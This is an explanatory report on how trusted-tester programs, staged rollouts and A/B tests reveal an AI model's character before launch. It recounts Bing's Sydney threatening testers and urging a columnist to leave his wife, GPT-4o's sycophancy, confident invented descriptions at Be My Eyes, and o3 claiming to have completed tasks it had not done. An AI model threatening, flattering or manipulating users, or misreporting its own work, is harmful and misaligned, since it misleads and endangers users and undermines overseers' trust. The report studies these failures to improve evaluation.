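# Trusted tester programs and limited releases as evidence of how an AI model behaves before launch

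## What are trusted tester programs and limited releases?

A limited release makes a new AI model, or a feature built on one, available for real use by fewer people than the final launch will reach. AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commonly run one before a launch. They may give the model to a few selected outsiders, invite volunteers, switch it on for a growing share of their users, or give it to a small random sample and compare the results with everyone else's. A trusted tester is a person or organisation outside the developer, chosen to use the unreleased model and report on it. Google used the phrase in 2023 for the people who tried its chatbot Bard before the public could.

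Other checks usually come earlier. In an offline evaluation, the developer scores the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, without live users. In hands-on testing, experienced staff talk with the model without a script and judge how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a review of ChatGPT updates that includes both, along with a trial on a small number of users. Checks inside the company expose no customers to a bad model, but they cover only the situations that staff thought to try. In June 2026, while discussing attempts to get round a new model's safeguards, OpenAI acknowledged that no test can stand in for every way of setting up a product, every multi-step attack or every "real-world workflow" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*).

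Production traffic, the conversations ordinary users have with a model after its full launch, gives a more accurate record of the model's behavior than any earlier test. But by then every user is exposed to any faults the model has. A limited release exposes fewer people to those faults, in exchange for a somewhat less accurate record.

### The four forms

| Form | Who gets in | Who chooses them | Do they know? | How long it lasts | What the developer records |
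|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected partners | Named people or organisations, from one company to some thousands of testers | The developer, sometimes with a government's approval | Yes | Weeks to months | Reports and complaints; conversations too, if the terms allow |
| Opt-in experiment | Any eligible user who wants to join | The users themselves | Yes | Often months | Feedback and usage |
| Staged rollout | A growing share of all users | The developer | Often not | From two days to about a month | Usage, complaints and technical faults at each stage |
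| A/B test | A random share of users, with others kept on the old version | Chance | Usually not | A week or more, if the aim is to measure | The same metrics for both groups |

Besides trusted testers, selected partners include early-access partners, which are customer companies that get a model before launch, usually to build a product on it. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the version of GPT-4 that can interpret pictures, describes one of the better-documented cases. From March 2023, Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for visually impaired people, used the model to describe photographs that its users took. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers took part at first. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers reported that the model made basic errors, sometimes in a confident, matter-of-fact tone. OpenAI also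 ran a separate three-month trial with more than a thousand testers and read samples of their traffic to learn what people asked about.

Developers cannot always read such traffic. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model open only to vetted organisations, customers must by default let the company retain data for 30 days for safety monitoring. But some eligible security customers may keep an existing "zero data retention" arrangement, and Anthropic depends largely on what those customers choose to tell it.

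In an opt-in experiment, the developer sets the conditions for joining and users decide whether to join. The standard example is Google's *Search Labs*, a page where people can turn on experimental search features and send feedback. A waitlist is a hybrid because people volunteer, but the company decides how many to admit and when.

A staged rollout releases a change to a growing share of users, with checks between the stages. The stages can be very short. OpenAI began rolling out an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. It did not announce the update beforehand because it expected users to find the change subtle. LinkedIn released ordinary website features more slowly. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) report in *SQR* that an average experiment there took four steps to reach all users, at about six days a step.

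An A/B test randomly assigns some users to the new version and keeps the others on the old one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than random variation can explain is likely to come from the new version. The other forms don't support this inference by themselves, but companies often combine them with A/B tests, as LinkedIn did at each step of its rollout. In its small tests of ChatGPT, OpenAI recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Ratings and choices are satisfaction metrics, which record users' own judgments of the product, while message counts, time spent and return visits are engagement metrics.

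Who chooses the testers can affect what the developer hears, because testers who depend on the developer's goodwill may fear losing access if they share unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report on large general-purpose models, therefore proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. In the releases described below, developers mostly chose the testers themselves.

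### From GPT-2 to the partner previews of 2026

The practice entered public debate with GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* but held back the full version, citing concern about malicious uses. The company instead published a much smaller version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Anyone could download each version once it was out. In a modern staged rollout, by contrast, the model stays the same and the number of users grows.

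*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how OpenAI used the intervals between releases for research. Four partner institutions studied the model. Cornell University examined how readily people believed synthetic text, the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect its output. OpenAI also published a legal agreement that other organisations could use for similar sharing. It said in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to release the full model.

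People in Cornell's survey gave the full GPT-2 model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous version, and OpenAI wrote that this small increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse up to that point, though Middlebury had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the model could only delay others from having one like it. All of this research concerned what people might do with GPT-2's text. It hardly addressed how the model treated its own user, because GPT-2 was not built to hold a conversation.

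Later releases moved from sizes of model to circles of users:

- In February 2023 Google opened Bard to trusted testers, and Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, said that the company would combine their feedback with its own tests of quality, safety and factual grounding. Six weeks later, as Fortune (2023) reported, Google replaced the small hand-picked group with a public waitlist.
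- In March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4 with customers already in place, including Duolingo, Morgan Stanley, Khan Academy and the government of Iceland, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases major new chatbot engine* (2023). Its ability to read images went to a single partner at first.
- In April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding flaws in software, to eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations, with no plan for general availability.
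- In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the US government had approved, as the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* recounts.

Solaiman (2023) surveyed release methods in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* and found no standard time frame for staged releases. She estimated that substantial research on social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

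### Three purposes that pull apart

Companies run limited releases to reduce harm, win customers and gather evidence. One program often serves all three purposes, but its design usually favors one and makes it somewhat less effective for the others.

Releasing a new version to a small share of users limits the harm it can do but makes its effects harder to measure. If a company splits all its traffic between the new version and the old one, and a share *q* gets the new version, the variance of the measured difference (the square of its typical random error) is proportional to 1/[*q*(1 − *q*)]. This expression equals 4 with an even split, which gives the most precise measurement, and about 21 when 5% of users get the new version. The random error over the same period is therefore about 2.3 times as large with the 5% release.

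Xu and colleagues concluded that small early steps should contain damage, not decide whether a feature is good. They advised holding the large comparison for at least a week, partly because a one-day test over-represents heavy users. In one of their examples, a change that costs a company 1% of its revenue goes undetected at a 10% step even after two weeks, so a week at 5% with no detected problems is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

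A program built to win customers has a different weakness, which is that its partners test the model for their own products. *OpenAI Gears Up for Business*, relaying a report by the news site The Information, describes a sales team that offered companies access to GPT-4 before launch, along with engineers to help them build products on it. Khan Academy built an educational chatbot, and Morgan Stanley built a tool for querying financial documents. Such partners can tell a developer a good deal about whether the model teaches algebra or finds the right clause, but they are poorly placed to notice how it answers someone who writes to it about a failing marriage.

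Project Glasswing's first priority is preventing harm. Anthropic chose organisations that maintain important software so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools, and it promised a public report within 90 days on what it had learned and which vulnerabilities had been fixed. Security engineers who use a model to examine code may well catch it misreporting its own work, but they will see much less of how it treats a lonely or credulous person.

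One stated aim of Bard's first phase was to gather evidence. Pichai explained that Google was starting with a smaller version of its model because it needed less computing power, which let the company serve more people and collect more feedback. As a result, testers were judging the smaller version.

### Behavioral evidence, and why character is hard to test

Behavioral evidence is a record of what a model did with a user. A transcript in which the model calls a hopeless business plan brilliant is behavioral evidence of flattery. A thumbs-up from the pleased user is evidence about the user's reaction. With enough transcripts, a developer can estimate prevalence, the share of responses or conversations in which a behavior occurs. Even a large number of ratings and return visits does not provide that estimate.

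Character here means a model's stable tendencies in dealing with people, such as honesty, flattery, hostility or encouragement of dependence. Capability means what the model can do, which is far easier to examine. When GPT-4 launched, OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. Such an exam has a marking scheme, and the result does not depend on who is asking or on their earlier conversations with the model.

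Dependence, by contrast, doesn't show up in any single answer. It develops as a person returns day after day and the model encourages or discourages the habit. Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, can build up in the same way. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next, had in some cases made the effects of sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad increase. A tester who used a new account for ten minutes would miss these effects.

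The same words can also be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. Warm agreement does little harm when somebody is choosing a birthday present. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI lists more serious forms, such as validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions, and how harmful these are depends on the user's state. The mix of users also changes over time, and OpenAI said it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice even a year earlier. Business customers can also write standing instructions that set the model's style, so the same model may be brisk in a banking tool and effusive in a companion app.

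The hardest problem is that users may like a character flaw that harms them. Most product testing relies on users to complain. When a Be My Eyes tester reported that the model had "very confidently" described a menu item that was not there, OpenAI could work on the problem. If a model tells a user that their anger is justified, the user has no such reason to complain and may press the thumbs-up button instead. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. Limited releases that rely on complaints and ratings would therefore probably catch a hostile model much sooner than a flattering one.

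## Which character problems have limited releases caught?

Two of the better-documented cases date from 2023. In February, people with early access to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot found that it could threaten them or declare its love for them. Within ten days of opening the trial, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. From March, testers in the Be My Eyes pilot reported that GPT-4 described things that were not in their photographs. Users noticed and reported the fault in both cases. OpenAI has since measured flattery during a limited release too, but by grading the model's replies itself.

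### Bing's early tests in India

Microsoft was testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in its search engine, Bing, long before most people heard of it. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, quotes a company spokesperson who dated the first tests, in India, to late 2020. Digital Trends relayed reports of further tests in India and Indonesia between November 2022 and January 2023.

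On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum about how the chatbot had treated her. One reply she pasted into the thread was "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). The programmer Simon Willison found the thread the following February and pointed out in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) that it predated ChatGPT's release by a week and already showed the faults that had since made Bing notorious. The chatbot argued, insisted on false claims, kept returning to an imaginary battle between its creator and somebody called Sophia, and told the user it did not need or want her feedback.

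Another person on the forum wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative could not tell what the complaint was about and asked whether it was about Bing. Three months later Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". According to Matsakis, Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

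A possible reason they missed them appears in a reader's comment on a newsletter post by Marcus, an author who writes about AI. The comment reproduces what looks like a longer version of Parakhin's message, in which he adds that the team was concentrating on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI). The comment gives no source, so it is weak evidence by itself. But it would fit the rest of the story, since a team that sorts its feedback under those headings could easily have no category for a report that the chatbot was rude.

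Parakhin's quiet year is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Microsoft seems to have changed the model during the tests. In 2023 the company described the India chatbot as based on "earlier models", but in April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tried GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, without telling them and without clearance from a safety board it had set up with OpenAI to review such releases. Microsoft first denied that GPT-4 was involved and later confirmed it, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), a summary of the investigation by the Indian outlet Madhyamam. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, adds that OpenAI's chief executive did not tell his board about the test.

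If Microsoft moved Indian users to GPT-4 only toward the end of 2022, then most of the complaint-free year reflects the behavior of older, weaker models, and the new one drew complaints fairly soon. The secrecy also made problems harder to catch, because people who don't know they are testing something have little idea where to report a fault, and a safety board can't ask for the results of a trial it hasn't heard of.

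### The February 2023 preview

Microsoft announced the new Bing on February 7, 2023, and began admitting people from a waitlist the same day. Two weeks later it had let in more than a million people in 169 countries, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*. This was a limited release by this report's definition, although larger than most companies' full launches. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had written that researchers, policy experts and engineers studied the possible harms beforehand and built ways to measure them.

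Testers soon began publishing conversations that this work had not prevented. The most famous was a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. In his account, republished in The Irish Times as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023), Roose says the chatbot announced "out of nowhere" that it loved him, then tried to convince him that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife. He adds that it had argued with other early testers and threatened some for trying to violate its rules. One of them, Marvin von Hagen, had posted the chatbot's hidden instructions online. When he asked the chatbot what it thought of him, it found his posts through a web search and replied that its rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot also argued with another user about the release date of an *Avatar*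 film, maintaining that the year was still 2022.

After seven days, Microsoft published its own findings in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. The post first reports that engagement was up and that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. It then reports that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or didn't fit its intended tone. Microsoft offered two explanations: a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company thought most people would never encounter the problem, because it took a lot of prompting to produce.

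That last claim fits Roose's conversation, in which he deliberately probed the chatbot's limits. It fits the *Avatar* dispute less well, since someone asking about a film isn't trying to provoke the chatbot. The complaint from India doesn't sound like it came from someone trying to do that either.

The 71% figure has little bearing on these problems, which arose in chat. When Microsoft repeated the figure a week later, it specified that the thumbs-up ratings were for the search and answer features, and neither post gives a rating for chat. Between the two posts, newspapers around the world printed Roose's account and Microsoft restricted the chatbot. The figure stayed the same, either because Microsoft had not updated it or because these events had not affected the ratings.

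The engagement figures were arguably misleading, because a two-hour session counts as heavy use whether the person is charmed or appalled. In its post, Microsoft thanked testers for "a few 2 hour chat sessions". It also noted with satisfaction that people were using chat for "social entertainment", which it called an example of a technology finding a market it had not fully envisioned. Some of that entertainment presumably came from the volatile personality that Microsoft was about to suppress.

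Testers who were free to publish what they saw exposed the fault, which the company's two main measures did not reveal. Several of these testers had large audiences. The chatbot had behaved in much the same way toward a user in India, but her complaint stayed on a support forum.

Microsoft argued in its first-week post that a product like this "can't be done solely in the lab". Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) gives that some support, reporting that Microsoft did not anticipate the trouble with long sessions because it had not come up in internal testing. But by February the fault had already appeared outside the lab, in a trial Microsoft was running. OpenAI had also cautioned Microsoft against moving so quickly, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing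 (Report)*. Matsakis points to an earlier warning from 2016, when Microsoft withdrew another chatbot from Twitter in under 24 hours after it began using racist language. She was willing to forgive executives for not reading a few forum posts, but thought they should have known that chatbots misbehave when users provoke them.

### The cap on conversation length

On February 17, ten days into the preview, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, with a turn being one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to clear the conversation and start again, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*.

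A chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so once it has written something hostile or lovesick, that tone can persist and intensify. Clearing the conversation removes the earlier text but doesn't change the model's underlying tendencies, and a user who provoked the chatbot within five turns would still get a bad answer.

Microsoft defended the cap by saying that the vast majority of testers found what they wanted within five turns, and that only about 1% of chat conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure understates the problem, because the trouble began at around 15 questions, or about 30 messages if replies count. The share of conversations long enough to go wrong must therefore have been above 1%. Even 1% is a lot in a trial of this size, about 10,000 conversations if a million people had held one each. Microsoft did not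 say in either post how many of the long conversations turned hostile, so its figures don't show how serious the fault was.

Microsoft then relaxed the limit in steps. Within days it allowed six turns a conversation and 60 a day, and on March 8 it raised the limit to ten turns, with up to 120 conversations a day. By June 1 the chatbot accepted 30 turns a conversation, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). Microsoft also planned a setting that would let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies, so people who liked a livelier chatbot could ask for one.

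This was in effect a staged rollout by length of conversation. That is sensible for a fault that grows with length, because at each step the developer can check whether bad replies have become more common before allowing longer sessions. Microsoft's stated reason for the first increase, however, was convenience. AI Business' *Microsoft Ups Bing AI Chatbot Limits, Tests New Feature* quotes the company as saying that the new ceiling should cover the "natural daily use" of most people.

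The cap also limited the evidence, because testers restricted to five or even ten questions couldn't hold the 15-question conversations in which the trouble had appeared. A month without reports of hostility in March 2023 would have shown that short conversations were mostly safe, but very little about whether Microsoft had fixed the model.

### Invented details and described faces at Be My Eyes

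The Be My Eyes pilot was smaller and slower, and it had a channel for complaints. The first group of nearly 200 people used the tool, Be My AI, until early August 2023 and sent feedback on more than 10,000 sessions, or roughly 50 per tester, according to Be My Eyes. The organisation then began admitting people from a waitlist. *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (Be My Eyes, 2023) reports that more than 19,000 testers had contributed by the launch announcement of September 25.

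The main character problem the testers found was misplaced confidence, as with the menu item that did not exist. Every model makes errors, so an error alone is weak evidence about character. But a wrong description that gives no sign of doubt also raises a question of honesty, because it misleads the user about how far to trust it. This matters more for users who can't see the photograph. They can discover an invented detail only by other means, such as asking a waiter or a sighted friend, so the testers' reports probably understate how often the model invented details.

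OpenAI responded by updating the model during the pilot, and testers noticed that it read printed text better and gave fuller descriptions. OpenAI claims it "noticeably reduced" the frequency and severity of errors, but it gives no error rates. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street. It also let them switch from the AI to a human volunteer, which gives blind users an independent check they otherwise lack.

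Testers also repeatedly asked for the tool to describe faces, including those of people they met, people on social media and themselves. Sighted people get this information at a glance. OpenAI was wary because analysing faces raises privacy concerns and legal questions and can produce biased descriptions. After what it called "many impassioned comments", it began designing safeguards that would let the product describe faces without identifying anyone by name.

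OpenAI's red teamers, experts hired to try to make a model misbehave before its release, had instead given the company reasons to make the model refuse more requests. They found that early versions drew stereotyped conclusions about people in pictures. When asked to advise a woman in a photograph, for example, the model focused on her body weight. OpenAI responded by making the model refuse such requests, and called the approach conservative. Experts whose job is to find harmful answers will tend to push a developer toward more refusals. The pilot showed what people who depended on the answers lost when the model refused, and OpenAI probably could not have learned that from its own staff.

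OpenAI sampled July and August 2023 traffic from its separate three-month trial, looking in particular for attempts to identify people, get medical advice and break CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. About 20% of the sampled prompts were general requests to explain or describe an image. On closer review, OpenAI found people asking for diagnoses, treatment recommendations and advice about medication.

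OpenAI knew about requests for diagnoses because it had decided in advance to look for them. A person who receives a plausible diagnosis has no obvious reason to complain. The traffic showed that people would ask for diagnoses, and medically trained red teamers found that the model sometimes interpreted a medical image correctly and sometimes gave a wrong answer to the same question. Each finding was more useful because of the other. OpenAI concluded that the model was not fit for any medical function.

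### Flattery, dependence and false reports in GPT-5's tests

The same approach later worked for sycophancy, showing that a limited release can produce evidence about a fault that users enjoy. In April 2025, OpenAI's A/B tests had favored an update to GPT-4o that turned out to flatter its users. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how, for its next major model, the company had a random sample of replies from early A/B tests graded for sycophancy and found it much less often than in GPT-4o.

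In August 2025 OpenAI called emotional dependence "particularly challenging to measure", partly because it appeared to be rare at the time, and said that it was consulting clinicians and researchers who study how people use computers. It may be less rare than it appeared, because a grader who reads single replies drawn at random would miss most of a habit that builds up over weeks. Even if few replies in such a sample showed dependence, a small group of heavy users could still have a serious problem.

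OpenAI also reports that its earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or completed tasks when it had not, a kind of dishonesty that users would often fail to notice. To measure this, OpenAI asked models questions about images after removing the images. It classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for the GPT-5 model built for harder problems. In a similar test with broken web-browsing tools, the figures were 61% and 11%.

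These were offline evaluations with no live users. They worked because OpenAI had designed the tasks so that an honest model would have to admit failure. In a limited release, the user would have received a complete-looking answer and might well have been satisfied.

### What makes a problem easy to catch

The cases differ in how often the problem occurred, how much of a conversation a person had to see to recognise it, and how users felt about it.

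| Problem | How often it occurred | How much a person must see | Users' reaction | How the developer learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility and threats (Bing) | No published rate; Microsoft linked it to long sessions | Usually a long conversation | Anger or alarm | Testers' posts and press reports, after a missed forum complaint |
| Declarations of love (Bing) | No published rate | A long conversation | Disturbed Roose; others may have enjoyed the drama | A published transcript |
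| Confident invented details (Be My AI) | Often enough for testers to raise as a concern | One answer, if the user can check it | Satisfaction until the user finds out | Testers' reports |
| Limits on describing faces (Be My AI) | Testers raised it repeatedly | One answer | Frustration | Testers' requests |
| Requests for medical advice (GPT-4 with vision) | Present in sampled traffic | One exchange | Probably satisfaction | OpenAI read the traffic |
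| Sycophancy (GPT-5) | Common enough to measure in a random sample | One answer, though it can build up | Often pleasure | OpenAI had sampled replies graded |
| Emotional dependence | Apparently low | Weeks of use | Often pleasure | OpenAI was still working on a measure in August 2025 |

Almost any trial can catch a problem that appears in a single answer. Whether it catches problems that build up over a conversation or over weeks depends on its design, and neither of the large 2023 trials was designed in a way that would have revealed users' dependence on the model. The Be My Eyes pilot lasted five months, which is long enough for habits to form, but its testers mostly wanted photographs described. Bing's testers could have conversations of any length about anything, but their trial lasted only ten days.

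Users' reactions appear to matter at least as much. Every problem that users brought to light had angered, frightened, frustrated or misled somebody. To find problems that were likely to please users, developers had to name them beforehand and then read or grade conversations. This supports the suspicion that limited releases catch what irritates people more readily than what pleases them, though there are exceptions among these cases.

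The forum complaint from India is the clearest example. The user was very irritated and described the fault accurately in writing, but her complaint went to a representative who did not know what Sydney was, and Microsoft launched the preview without knowing about it. Irritation helps only if the complaint reaches someone who recognises that it describes a fault in the model. Be My Eyes had a channel that did this for its 200 testers.

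Bing's declarations of love also fit the rule poorly, but in the opposite way. A chatbot that professes devotion could please many people, and some testers clearly enjoyed the preview's wilder conversations. When Microsoft imposed the cap, many users protested that it had made the chatbot useless. Yet the behavior came to light within days because it also reached a newspaper columnist who found it disturbing. In a large and varied group of testers, a fault that pleases most people may still repel a few. That helps the developer only if it pays attention to those few, whose reactions an average rating hides.

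GPT-5's A/B tests are the best counterexample, since OpenAI directly measured flattery, a fault that pleases users, in a limited release. The tests also suggest that the bias toward catching irritating faults comes from relying on complaints and ratings and is avoidable in live use, since developers can check the replies for flattery even if no one objects to it.

Half a dozen cases are also too few to support much confidence in the pattern, and they became public because somebody noticed a problem. If a pilot's users enjoyed a fault and the developer never looked for it, the pilot would not be among these cases, so they can't show how often this happens. A fairer test would start with faults that surfaced only after a full launch and check whether conversations from the earlier trials already contained evidence of them. Outsiders can rarely do this because developers hold the conversations.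 They could in Bing's case only because an annoyed user had pasted the replies into a public forum.

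## Do early testers resemble the people who will use the model?

How closely early testers resemble later users depends on how the developer finds them. An A/B test assigns the new version at random, so the people who get it resemble the product's current users apart from random variation. Partner companies and volunteers are less typical. The developer picks partners for its own reasons, and people who turn on an experiment in Search Labs have sought it out.

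Differences between testers and later users matter only if they change how the model behaves. A model that miscounts the rows of a spreadsheet will probably do so for everybody, but whether it flatters someone may depend on what they ask and how they react to the answer. Five differences seem likely to affect the model's character: what people use it for, which product they use it in, how skilled they are with it, how vulnerable they are, and which language they write in.

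### Work and personal use

Most use of ChatGPT has nothing to do with work. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How People Use ChatGPT* that non-work messages rose from 53% of the total on consumer plans in June 2024 to 73% a year later, while total traffic grew from 451 million messages a day to about 2.6 billion. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, used software to classify about a million messages by topic and purpose so that nobody had to read them. The work share kept falling until at least December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026).

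Chatterji and colleagues found that the shift came mostly from existing users changing what they did with ChatGPT, rather than from new users. So even if a developer recruited testers who matched its users perfectly, the testers' conversations might no longer resemble the public's a year later.

Much of the "non-work" category is harmless material such as recipes, homework and workout plans. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role play. Zao-Sanders had earlier ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI, but based this on a hand-picked collection of online posts that Chatterji and colleagues considered unrepresentative. Even so, 1.9% of June 2025 traffic would be about 50 million messages a day.

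Claude's users lean more toward work. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) classified 46% of conversations on Claude's consumer site in November 2025 as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal. By February the personal share had reached 42%, partly because more casual users were signing up and some students were on holiday. In its June 2026 usage report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people turned from slide decks and business letters to emotional support and medical questions. Office staff who try a model from Monday to Friday will miss most of this personal use.

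Anthropic has also measured flattery in the conversations where it seems most likely to do harm. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and found that 6% came from people asking what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these. The rate was 25% when the subject was a relationship and 38% when it was spirituality. Relationships accounted for 12% of the requests for guidance, so flattery about relationships occurred in fewer than one in 500 of all conversations. A partner that uses Claude to check contracts could send it a million requests and never see this behavior.

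Volunteers can differ from the public in less obvious ways. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) draws on WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to a chatbot. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, accounted for 14.7% of the Australian conversations, compared with 28.8% in OpenAI's global figures. The volunteers used the chatbot more for both work and self-expression than OpenAI's users did. Country and date may explain some of the difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that volunteers simply use chatbots more for work and less for self-expression than the public does.

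Consumer data is also biased. OpenAI says in *Signals individual data* (2026) that its usage statistics leave out company accounts and its coding product Codex, and so probably understate business and technical use. A pilot with businesses is a reasonable sample if the developer plans to sell the model only to businesses, but it is less representative if the same model later goes into a consumer app.

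### The product around the model

Many early-access partners use a model through its API, which lets a company build the model into its own software. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 74% of its API traffic as work, compared with 46% on its consumer site. API requests carry nothing that links them to earlier ones, so Anthropic could analyse only single prompts and replies. A grader can spot a flattering sentence in such a sample but can't follow how a model's tone changes over an hour.

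People also hold shorter conversations in some products, even for the same task. According to Anthropic's June report, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Microsoft traced Bing's hostility to sessions of 15 or more questions. If Microsoft had tested the same model only in a product like Claude Code, it might never have seen a session that long.

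The partner's own instructions and filters also affect the evidence. Suppose a bank tells the model to discuss only accounts and payments, then reports that the model never flattered a customer. This shows that the bank's product works, but the developer learns much less about how the model behaves in a chat product without those restrictions, where users can raise personal subjects such as divorce. A partner can also make the model's behavior worse by giving it a name, a face and a chatty manner that the developer never tried.

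### Skill, distress and language

Experienced users seem to get better results. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had held accounts for at least six months with everybody else. The experienced group's conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 points after also adjusting for the model, the country and the type of use. Claude itself judged what counted as success, and people who had given up on it no longer lowered the average. The figures therefore show that long-standing users are a favorable sample, but not that practice makes people better at using the model.

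Experienced testers could miss a model's sycophancy because they may know to ask for the strongest objections to a plan, while a newcomer asks whether the plan is good and believes the answer. But skilled testers can also make a model look worse than it is, because some of them enjoy breaking it. Snap, which owns Snapchat, learned of many faults in its chatbot from people who were trying to trick it.

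People also use a model differently when they are new to it than they do later. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. A one-month pilot that recruits newcomers ends before they settle into heavier use, which is where a developer would expect to find dependence.

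Distress changes a conversation in ways that a calm tester may not reproduce. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those without pushback. Users pushed back most often when asking about relationships. Anthropic thinks Claude struggles to stay neutral when it has heard only one side of a story and the user objects to its answer. A tester with nothing at stake has little reason to keep disputing an answer about a relationship. Some people also told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Bad advice is more dangerous for them than for an employee of a partner company, who probably has a doctor and may have access to company lawyers.

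Language is the simplest mismatch to measure. By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had grown fastest in share of users since 2023, and each had at least a million users. A developer that pilots a model only in English has no direct evidence of how it behaves in these languages.

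People in different countries also use AI models for different things. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a four-country study with nearly the same title as the OpenAI paper, found that personal use ranged from 55% of conversations in Nigeria to 64% in Brazil. Health and wellness was the main personal subject in all four countries. The next most common uses were creative writing and current affairs in Nigeria, religion and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil. If other models, like Claude, flatter people most when discussing spirituality, users in Pakistan may get more flattery than an American pilot would suggest. This is a guess, because the two studies looked at different products and many religious questions have plain factual answers.

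### Correcting for a different mix

A developer can correct for some of these differences with arithmetic. Suppose a model flatters users in 0.1% of work conversations and 2% of conversations that ask for personal advice, and that work makes up almost all of the pilot's conversations but a smaller share of the public's.

| Kind of conversation | Rate of flattery | Share of the pilot | Share of public use |
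|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.1% | 95% | 70% |
| Personal advice | 2% | 5% | 30% |

The pilot's overall rate of flattery is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%. After launch, it is 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 2% = 0.67%, about 3.4 times as high, even though the model has not changed.

To predict the second figure from the pilot, the developer measures the rate in each group separately and then combines the rates in the public's proportions:

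*P* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Here *P* is the predicted prevalence, *r* is the rate the pilot found in each of the *k* groups, and *w* is that group's share of public use. An equivalent method weights each pilot conversation by its group's public share divided by its pilot share. Each personal-advice conversation then counts 0.30/0.05 = 6 times, and each work conversation about 0.74 times.

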